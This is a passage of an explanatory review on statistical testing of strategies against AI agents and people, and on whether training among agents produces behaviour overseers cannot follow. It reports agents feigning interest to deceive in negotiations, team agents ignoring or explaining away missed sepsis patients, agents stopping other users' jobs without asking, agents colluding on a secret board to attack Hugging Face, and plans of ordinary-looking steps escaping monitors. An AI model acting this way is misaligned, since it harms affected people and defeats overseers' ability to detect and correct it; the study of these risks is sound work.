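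Luck sometimes makes a useless strategy beat the baseline or keeps a useful one from beating it. Testers usually plan for a 5% chance of a statistically significant result if the strategy has no effect, and an 80% chance, called the test's power, if the effect is as large as they expect.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing language models that also works for games. In its simplest form, the number of games needed with each strategy is

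n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (sum of the variances) / gap²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of one game is p(1 − p), which is about 0.25 when the win rate p is near 50%. Comparing the suspect strategy with the baseline against agents involves two win rates, so the variances add up to 0.5. For a gap of 20 points, n = 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.04, or about 98 games with each strategy. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, uses a rounded version of the same rule, which gives 100.

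The asymmetry combines four win rates, each with its own random error. The variances now add up to 1, so n = 7.85 × 1 / 0.04, or about 196 games in each of the four cells. The total is 784 games, four times the original total of 196, because there are twice as many cells and each needs twice as many games.

| Gain against agents | Gain against people | Asymmetry | Games per cell | Total games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
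| 20 points | −20 points | 40 points | 49 | 196 |
| 20 points | 0 | 20 points | 196 | 784 |
| 20 points | 6 points | 14 points | 400 | 1,600 |
| 20 points | 10 points | 10 points | 785 | 3,140 |

Halving the asymmetry quadruples the number of games needed, so detecting the weak form can take a very large number of games. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about interactions in general: an interaction half as large as the main effect needs 16 times the sample.

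A tester who spread only 196 games over the four cells would have about a 10% chance of detecting a 10-point asymmetry. The estimates that did reach significance would average more than 30 points, because only estimates inflated by chance would be large enough. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) works through this case and finds that significant results overstate the true effect more than threefold.

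A small pilot study doesn't help much in choosing the number of games, because with 20 games in each cell, the estimated asymmetry could easily be off by 40 points. Gelman and colleagues suggest starting from the effect expected if everything works as intended, halving it because effects vary, and often halving it again because many people won't respond at all. With both halvings, a tester who hopes for an asymmetry of 40 points should plan for 10.

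Testing agents and people separately doesn't reduce the number of games needed. Suppose a strategy raises the win rate from 50% to 65% against agents and from 50% to 60% against people, with 100 games in each of the four conditions. The gains differ by only 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −14 to 24, so these results don't show that the strategy works better against agents. It would be a mistake to conclude that it works only on agents because the gain against agents is statistically significant and the gain against people isn't. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011) reviewed 513 articles and found that 79 had made this mistake, while 78 had tested the difference correctly.

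### Several games from the same person

These figures assume that every game is independent, but someone who wins one game is more likely to win the next. If results from the same person have a correlation of ρ and each person plays m games, the number of games needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each person plays five games and the correlation is 0.2, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. Each human cell then needs 196 × 1.8, or about 353 games, which takes 71 people.

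| Games per person | Games per human cell | People per human cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 196 |
| 5 | 353 | 71 |
| 10 | 549 | 55 |
| 50 | 2,117 | 43 |

Even with unlimited games per person, the tester would need about 40 people in each cell, because extra games can't average out the differences between people. If the question is how people respond the first time they meet a strategy, each person supplies only one useful game.

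The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and real correlations can reduce precision more. Miller analysed a reading test that asks many questions about each passage and found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. A tester would need about nine times as many questions to make up for that.

Agent games are cheap, so the tester can run more of them and recruit fewer people. According to *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, the error in the asymmetry depends mainly on the smallest cells. With 2,000 games in each agent cell, each human cell needs only about 103 independent games instead of 196. At five games per person, that means 38 people instead of 71. Adding even more agent games would barely reduce the number of people, because each human cell needs at least 98 independent games however many the agents play.

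### Showing that a strategy fails against people

A strategy fails against people if it brings no useful gain, and a non-significant result is not enough to show this. Suppose the suspect strategy and the baseline each play 98 games against people and win half. The measured gain is zero, but the one-sided 95% upper bound on the gain is nearly 12 percentage points, so the strategy might still work fairly well.

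A post on the research-methods blog Data Colada describes a 1988 paper in which Strack and colleagues reported that people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth than between their lips. A second experiment tested whether the effect shrank if people held the pen only after seeing the cartoons. It needed at least 62 people per group to match the statistical power of the first, but had 21. The difference wasn't significant, and Strack and colleagues took this as support for their theory.

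To do better, the tester decides in advance how large a gain would matter, say 10 points, and tries to rule out a gain that large. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews* warns against using the observed effect instead. Only one direction matters, so 1.64 replaces 1.96 in the formula. If the true gain is zero, the tester needs (1.64 + 0.84)² × 0.5 / 0.01, or about 309 independent games with each strategy. At five games per person, that becomes 556 games from 112 people. Ruling out a gain of 5 points takes four times as many.

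An equivalence test rules out both a gain and a loss of 10 points, which takes about 428 independent games with each strategy. The tester needs this test to claim that the strategy makes no real difference against people, but not to claim that the strategy fails. Failure is much easier to show if the strategy does harm. If it does 10 points worse against people, about 77 games with each strategy are enough to rule out a gain of 10.

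The same calculation works for money. In the laptop example, suppose the prices buyers pay have a standard deviation of $30 in every group. Detecting the $41 asymmetry would then take about 46 buyers per cell, including those who walk away. Ruling out a gain of $5 or more from people would take about 99 people per opening, and showing that the odd line loses money with people would take about 231 per opening. The tester would therefore need more people to show the failure than to detect the asymmetry.

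If a strategy has never won, there is a simpler calculation. A strategy with a true win rate of p loses n independent games in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest win rate that the losses leave reasonably possible:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The Go novice in *Human games* beat the ring adversary twice. With only those two games, the 95% upper bound on the adversary's win rate is 1 − √0.05, or 78%, so they can't show that it usually loses, even to him. The adversary would have to lose 29 straight games to bring the bound below 10%, and 59 to bring it below 5%. If one person plays all those games, the bound applies only to that person.

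### Points or odds

Earlier examples showed that the measure of success can create or remove a weak-form asymmetry. It can also reverse one. Suppose a strategy raises the win rate from 50% to 70% against agents and from 90% to 98% against people:

| | Against agents | Against people |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 20 | 8 |
| Odds of winning | From 1 to 2.3 | From 9 to 49 |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.85 | 1.69 |

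The strategy helps more against agents when measured in percentage points, but twice as much against people when measured in log-odds (the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses). This is because cutting the loss rate against people from 10% to 2% changes the odds a lot.

A tester can switch from points to log-odds without meaning to, because logistic regression, the usual method for analysing wins and losses, works in log-odds. Its interaction term here would be negative, although the asymmetry in points is positive. A 2017 Data Colada post on economics papers discusses the same problem. If the claim is about points, the tester should convert the regression's results to points. Points are the natural choice for a company that earns a fixed amount per win.

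*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* notes that an interaction smaller than both main effects might be an artifact of the measurement scale. In this example, the strategy helps against both agents and people, and people lose more often than agents whichever strategy they face. The interaction is therefore smaller than both main effects, and the scale might explain the asymmetry. The strong form doesn't have this problem.

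### A thousand games against one model

A thousand games against copies of one language model show precisely how a strategy does against that model, but provide almost no evidence of how it would do against others. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), a study with over 500,000 model responses, likewise doesn't treat repeated calls to a model as independent members of a population.

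Suppose a strategy gains 40 points against half of all models and nothing against the rest, so its average gain is 20. A tester who plays many games against one model will find a gain of about 40 or about zero, with a small error bar either way. With four randomly chosen models, the choice of models alone gives the average a standard error of 10 points, and with sixteen models it is still 5, no matter how many games the tester plays against each.

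All 180,098 negotiations in the competition won by NegoMate used GPT-4o-mini, so they are a sample of one model. The rock-paper-scissors comparison used six models, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, noticeably changed the result. Models from the same developer may also share weaknesses, so six models could amount to fewer than six independent opponents.

The number of models a tester needs depends on the claim they want to make. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. The same distinction applies to opponents. A company that sells to users of three known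 buying agents can test those three thoroughly, but it would need to test many more to make a claim about buying agents in general.

Each model also needs repeated runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results still varied at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's word choice least random. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under test and can make the average less precise.

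### Searching hundreds of strategies

A tester who tries 200 strategies with no asymmetry should expect about ten significant results from a 5% test, five of them in the direction the tester is looking for. One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by 200. The 1.96 in the formula then rises to 3.66, and detecting a 20-point asymmetry takes about 507 games per cell instead of 196. Testing all 200 strategies this way would take over 400,000 games, half of them with people.

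Searching with agents alone and testing only the best candidate on people is far cheaper, but it can create a false asymmetry. Suppose none of the 200 strategies has any effect, and the tester compares each with the baseline over 98 games apiece. Each measured gain has a standard error of about 7 points. The luckiest of the 200 will typically be about 2.7 standard errors above zero, so it will seem to gain almost 20 points. In fresh games with people, it gains nothing. The tester would then report a strong-form asymmetry of about 20 points, even though the strategy has no effect on either agents or people.

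To avoid this, the tester needs to run new games with both agents and people, and must leave the search results out of the formula. The confirmation then tests only one strategy, so 196 independent games per cell are enough again. If the claim covers models that weren't used in the search, some of the agents should run on new models, because the search may have found a quirk of the original ones.

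*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network representing nine countries and the European Union, gives similar advice. It recommends tuning methods on one set of questions and reporting results on another, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It also recommends calculating statistical power, reporting uncertainty and registering the plan in advance. The guidance doesn't formally cover tests of agents, but says many of its practices apply to them.

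### Taking luck out of the score

Some noise can be removed without playing more games. Bakhtin and colleagues had only 26 two-player Diplomacy games between DORA and people, so they adjusted the scores for DORA's luck. On each turn, DORA drew its action at random from a list with known probabilities. Once the opponent's orders were visible, DORA's value network could estimate how well every action on the list would have done against them. The luck on turn t is

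δₜ = Q(action drawn, opponent's action) − average of Q over all the actions DORA might have drawn

where Q is the estimated value and the average uses DORA's own probabilities. If R is the result of the game, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, then

adjusted result = R − (δ₁ + δ₂ + … )

For example, suppose DORA attacks with probability 0.6 and defends with probability 0.4. Against the orders the opponent gave, attacking is worth 2 and defending is worth −3. The average is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, so if DORA attacked, it was lucky by 2. The luck averages zero over many draws, so subtracting it doesn't favour either side, even if the value estimates are wrong.

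In informal test matches, the adjustment roughly halved the variance and therefore the number of independent games needed. In DORA's 13 games as France against people, the adjustment reduced the standard error from 12 points to 7 and the score from 73% to 66%. Bakhtin and colleagues had committed to the method before they put the human results together, so they couldn't have picked whichever score looked better.

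The standard errors still treat the games as independent, although only five people played them. DORA won all 13 games as Austria, which gives an unadjusted standard error of zero because the results never varied. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that the true standard error must be larger. After 13 straight wins, the true win rate could be as low as 79%, by the same formula used for the Go novice's games.

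Removing luck lowers the number of people needed by less when each person plays several games, because it doesn't reduce the differences between people. In the earlier example with five games each, halving the variance of a single game would reduce the number of people per cell from 71 to about 51, rather than to 36.

Pairing can reduce the number of games needed with agents. A buying agent with no memory can face both openings for the same laptop, and the tester can analyse the difference in profit. If the two results have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the comparison. People would remember the first opening, so the tester can't pair their games in the same way. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, handles both pairing and clustering.

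The luck adjustment also depends on good value estimates, which may be hard to get when testing an exploit. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost its ring. An adjustment based on such estimates would still be unbiased, but it would remove little of the noise and might add some.

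## Does training among agents produce behaviour that overseers cannot follow?

If agents learn mostly from each other, they may come to act in ways their overseers can't follow, and the overseers might then not notice when something goes wrong. This worry combines three claims: that the behaviour is unfamiliar, that people can't understand it, and that it does harm.

Claims that behaviour is unfamiliar, beyond people's understanding, or harmful each need their own evidence. Behaviour is unfamiliar if people in the same position would rarely act that way, which a tester can measure with the surprise scores used to screen exploits. It is beyond people's understanding if they still can't explain or predict it after studying records of it. It is harmful if it leaves somebody worse off. The ring exploit in Go was unfamiliar and defeated KataGo, but a person learned it from game records well enough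 to use it without a computer. Flattery is familiar and easy to understand but can still do a lot of harm.

### Private hints in Hanabi

The best evidence of unfamiliar behaviour comes from the card game Hanabi, where some self-play agents used colour hints to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play. Players work together to build five coloured stacks, each numbered from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A hint can only identify the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. Hints are scarce, so good human players also use them to convey more than their literal meaning.

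Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how private these codes can be. One kind of self-play agent scored about 24 points in Hanabi with copies of itself but fewer than 3 with agents trained the same way from a different random start. Each training run had settled on its own code, which was as strange to agents from other runs as it would be to a person. The code therefore didn't reflect a deep insight into Hanabi that people lack.

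Hu and colleagues addressed this by shuffling the colour names separately for each partner during training. If one agent's red is the other's blue, a rule that "red" means "play your newest card" stops working, and agents have to rely on conventions that don't depend on arbitrary labels. In a small test with 20 people, an agent trained this way scored about 16 points, compared with about 9 for an ordinary self-play agent.

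Siu and colleagues (2021) then paired 29 people with one of these improved agents and with a program that followed hand-written rules. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based program and rated it higher on almost every question about teamwork. Twenty-nine people are too few to show that the two were equally good partners, but people can evidently find an agent frustrating to work with even when the score shows little sign of a problem.

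Neither study tested whether people could learn the agents' conventions from an explanation. Keen human players also use elaborate conventions that baffle newcomers until they read a guide, and the meaning of the "red" hint can be explained in one sentence. The Hanabi results, in which the only harm was a low score, are good evidence that training among agents produces unfamiliar behaviour, but little evidence of whether people could understand that behaviour if they tried.

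### Negotiators that drifted from English

Agents that start from human language can drift away from it. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis and colleagues (2017) had pairs of agents divide up books, hats and balls, which each agent valued differently. The agents first learned to imitate about 5,800 negotiations between people. They then practised with each other, and each was rewarded according to the value of the items it received. When both agents kept learning, their messages diverged from English. The reward depended only on the deal, so it did not penalise messages that people couldn't understand, as long as the other agent could respond to them.

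Lewis and colleagues solved this by letting only one of the two agents learn. The other agent kept the habits it had picked up from people and responded sensibly only to something like English, so the learning agent would have scored lower if it had drifted from English.

Newspapers later described the drift as a secret language, but Lewis and colleagues didn't test whether people could decode it. Some of the agents that kept to English learned to feign interest in an item that was worthless to them, so that they could later "concede" it in exchange for something they did want. This behaviour was more harmful than the drift but also more familiar, since any experienced haggler would recognise the trick.

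Lewis and colleagues' models were tiny by current standards, and the experiment is mostly of historical interest. But their agents had started from human text, which weakens the common reassurance that today's language models will stay understandable because they start from it too. In Diplomacy, the agent that started from human games did worse and worse with agents trained on human data as its self-play continued. Bakhtin and colleagues mention an earlier Diplomacy agent that self-play made stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among imitations of people. Starting from human behaviour gives an agent human conventions, but it may lose them if later training rewards only success with other agents.

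### Ready-trained agents in teams

Much of the recent evidence of harm comes from agents that researchers grouped together after training. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the ways groups of agents can fail by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents want the same outcome but fail to reach it; in conflict, they want different outcomes; and in collusion, they cooperate when people don't want them to. The paper also lists seven factors that raise the risk. One, selection pressures, covers training that favours undesirable behaviour, but others, such as agents having different information, can cause trouble however the agents were trained.

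In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied miscoordination by asking either a single agent or a team to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. But treating enough patients to catch 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money.

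Teams tended to save money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer looked after its own part, and teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data. When an agent in a team noticed that the program was missing sick patients, it was more likely than a single agent to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. Accounting for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to 4 points.

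That result is a correlation, and the language model that did the labelling had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation. The behaviours also explained less in a second task, recommending news articles, where they consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model. But the effect of giving someone responsibility was tested experimentally. Teams did much better when the manager put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety and also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

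This behaviour is harmful, at least compared with what the same model does alone, but it resembles how people behave in groups. Psychologists have studied diffusion of responsibility among human bystanders since the 1960s, and a hospital or an engineering firm might try the same remedy that worked on the agents. The experiment also does not show that training among agents caused the behaviour. Srinivasan and colleagues did not train any models, and they suggest that the agents may have kept to their assigned parts because developers train models to follow instructions closely.

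### One agent each, or one for everyone

Agents that serve different people have more reason to conflict. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single agent act for everybody. The users shared a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a project before a deadline, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The agents in the table could message each other.

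| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent per user | Opus 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Code queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

The first two rows show how much of the best achievable value the agents secured. The last row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

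With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% when teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models instead often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking. Runs where this happened usually scored higher overall, so an overseer who looked only at the total score would have missed the harm to individual users.

In the clinic, the details of some urgent cases arrived over several calls. In 80% of those where Opus 5's team missed the deadline, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so lack of information was often not the problem. On the runs that both kinds of team completed, Opus 5 agents succeeded 69.5% of the time when they could message each other and 81.0% when they couldn't. But simple instructions, such as to book the patient before ending the call, raised the messaging team's overall success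 rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the single agent's.

Paliskara and colleagues didn't train the agents together, so their results can't show what such training would do. They also had no human teams for comparison. People sharing a budget may well sit back or take more than their share too, and we can't tell from these results whether agents do so more often.

### When every agent reacts in the same way

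Agents running on the same model can cause problems without sending messages, because they tend to respond alike to the same information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents, each able to send a job to one of two services or wait. A group could complete eight jobs if at least six agents chose service A and at least two chose service B. When all nine saw the same record of past successes, groups left some of this capacity unused.

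Part of the remedy was to give the agents different numbers as an extra input. In two of the models, groups whose members saw different numbers completed more jobs than groups whose members saw the same number, because the agents were less likely to crowd onto the same service. Agents chose each service about as often overall in both conditions, so someone who studied them one at a time would have seen almost no difference.

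*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) includes a comparison with people, which most of this work lacks. Given the same warning, people took the less crowded road and language-model agents avoided it. The agents apparently expected other drivers to respond to the warning, and they kept avoiding the emptier road even though this made their own trips longer. In one set of mixed groups with many agents, people's trips averaged 44 minutes and agents' trips averaged 80. The agents' behaviour is unfamiliar and counterproductive, but the proposed cause is that they share a model and receive the same message, not that they trained together.

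### Agents that organise themselves

In the summer of 2026, AI agents cooperated on a large scale without being asked to. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a very hard security test. About 1,200 of them found each other on a secret message board and organised themselves into a hierarchy, and roughly 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. This was collusion in the sense used by Hammond et al., and it caused real harm.

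It is unclear whether earlier training contributed. Outside investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. They did not investigate earlier incidents during training, so we can't tell from their findings whether the agents had learned from each other to cooperate like this.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio offers an explanation that doesn't depend on training among agents. He points out that models first learn to imitate text written by people pursuing their own goals. Trial-and-error training then rewards models for completing tasks and for pleasing the people who rate their answers. A system trained this way behaves as if it were looking for the actions that best achieve its goals. If several agents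 have overlapping goals, those actions often include communicating and working together, even if nobody has trained the agents to cooperate.

Bengio presents these ideas as hypotheses. The studies he cites on flattery and self-preservation tested individual models and support the claim that ordinary training can produce bad behaviour. He extends this claim to groups of agents based on reasoning about what a rational goal-seeker would do and on reports of recent incidents. If his reasoning is right, keeping agents apart during training wouldn't prevent them from colluding later.

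Bengio argues that treating a model as a goal-seeker makes its behaviour predictable, which counts against the idea that people can't understand agents trained among other agents. Any teacher would understand agents that lie to pass a test or join forces to beat it.

### Explaining behaviour and predicting it

People have usually been able to explain agents' strange behaviour after studying it. They worked out the ring exploit from game records and the meaning of the private hints from Hanabi games, and investigators could reconstruct much of the attack on Hugging Face from what the agents left behind. But that attack lasted several days, and an explanation that comes afterwards is too late to help overseers stop it.

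Predicting the behaviour of a group is harder. The sepsis task produced the largest gap between teams and single agents for Mythos Preview, at 59 points, but on the news task the same model had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. The other four had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that an operator can't forecast how a team will behave from tests of single agents. Even a test of the team on one task may be a poor guide to its behaviour on another. This supports a modest version of the claim that people can't understand agents, namely that they may understand each agent's actions and still not foresee what the group will do.

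The better-known examples may also make agents seem easier to understand than they are. Researchers are more likely to publish a strange strategy once they can explain it, and overseers may never notice one they can't explain. The Go adversary's early wins are a rare known example of unexplained behaviour, since the expert on the team could find no pattern in them.

A direct test would have people study records of an agent's behaviour and then predict what it does in new situations. The tester could compare agents trained with each other against otherwise identical agents trained with people or alone. None of the studies above did this. In the Hanabi experiments, agents trained together behaved in unfamiliar ways, and in the team experiments, agents caused harm when they were put together without being trained together. But nobody seems to have shown that training agents together makes them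 both harmful and impossible for people to follow.

### Training tied to human play

Developers can make agents less likely to drift by penalising them for departing from human behaviour. Bakhtin and colleagues did this in no-press Diplomacy with an agent called Diplodocus. They first trained a network to imitate moves from human games. During self-play, each player then tried to maximise

reward − λ × distance from the imitation

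The number λ sets how much the distance matters. The agent plays only to win when λ is zero and just imitates people when λ is very large. Agents that only copy people's moves tend to play worse than the people they copy, so imitation alone isn't enough.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the agent chooses action a with probability π(a) and the imitation chooses it with probability τ(a), the distance is

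Σ π(a) × ln[π(a) / τ(a)]

where the sum covers all the actions. The distance is zero if the agent chooses every action exactly as often as the imitation does. It grows quickly if the agent often does things that people almost never do.

If Q(a) is the reward the agent expects from action a, the best policy under this rule makes π(a) proportional to τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ). Suppose people in some position support a neighbour's attack 90% of the time and attack alone 10% of the time, and attacking alone would raise the agent's expected share of the win by 10 percentage points, or 0.1. The agent's choice then depends on λ as follows:

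| λ | Chance that the agent attacks alone |
|---|---|
| Very large | 10% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 45% |
| 0.01 | More than 99.9% |

If both moves were equally good, the agent would choose each as often as people do, for any λ above zero. The penalty therefore matters most when moves earn similar rewards.

The penalty can select a human convention in the same way. In the corridor example, two agents score 1 each if both keep left or both keep right. If people keep right 95% of the time, always keeping right is a distance of 0.05 from human behaviour and always keeping left is a distance of 3, so a pair that keeps right scores higher after the penalty. But if λ is below about a third, two agents that already keep left will stay there, because an agent that switched alone would bump into the other. A small penalty therefore works better if the agents start out close to human behaviour.

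While planning, Diplodocus draws values of λ at random for all the players, which allows for people with different styles, some closer to the imitation than others. It then chooses its own move using a low λ. In effect, it predicts that others will play much as people do but searches more freely for a good reply.

### The Diplomacy tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus, with different settings for λ, in the 200-game tournament in which DORA had an average result. The 62 human participants ranged from beginners to experts. The two versions averaged scores of 26% and 27%, about twice DORA's and the highest among the 48 participants, human or AI, who played more than two games. The versions also came first and third in a rating that accounts for opponents' strength.

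This is strong evidence that an agent can learn largely through self-play and still do well among people. It is weaker evidence about the penalty's effect, because Diplodocus differed from DORA in other ways, including having human games to learn from, which DORA lacked. The agent that started from human games and then drifted is a better comparison, since it also had human data but no penalty. However, that comparison used agents in place of people.

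The tournament also measured only how well Diplodocus played, not how well people understood it. An agent that follows human conventions should be easier to predict, but a player can win by being hard to predict. To find out whether the penalty helps overseers, a tester would have to ask people to predict the agent's moves at several values of λ.

### What is lost by staying close to people

An agent that stays close to human play may miss good strategies that people haven't discovered. Suppose a move would turn a certain loss into a certain win, but people choose it only once in a million times. With λ at 0.1, the agent would choose it only about 2% of the time. With λ at 0.01, the agent would almost always choose the move, but it would also be much freer to abandon human habits elsewhere.

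A penalty on unusual moves is hardest to justify in two-player zero-sum games, where an agent doesn't need to share anyone's conventions. DORA beat leading players in two-player Diplomacy without training on human games, and a penalty might have kept it from finding some of its best moves. When an agent has to cooperate with people, an unusual move that confuses its partners may be worth less than it seems, so the agent gives up less by avoiding it.

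The penalty also requires records of what the right people do. An agent tied to the habits of expert Diplomacy players, for example, may confuse beginners. For new kinds of work, such as managing thousands of other agents, there may be no human records to imitate.

An agent that stays close to human behaviour can still do harm, because people also lie, collude and leave problems to others. Human negotiators bluff, so a penalty for departing from human behaviour would do little to discourage an agent from bluffing as often as they do. The penalty might also make some harmful plans harder to spot. Because it compares the agent with people one decision at a time, a plan made up entirely of ordinary-looking steps incurs very little penalty, and an overseer who watches for unusual actions would see nothing wrong.
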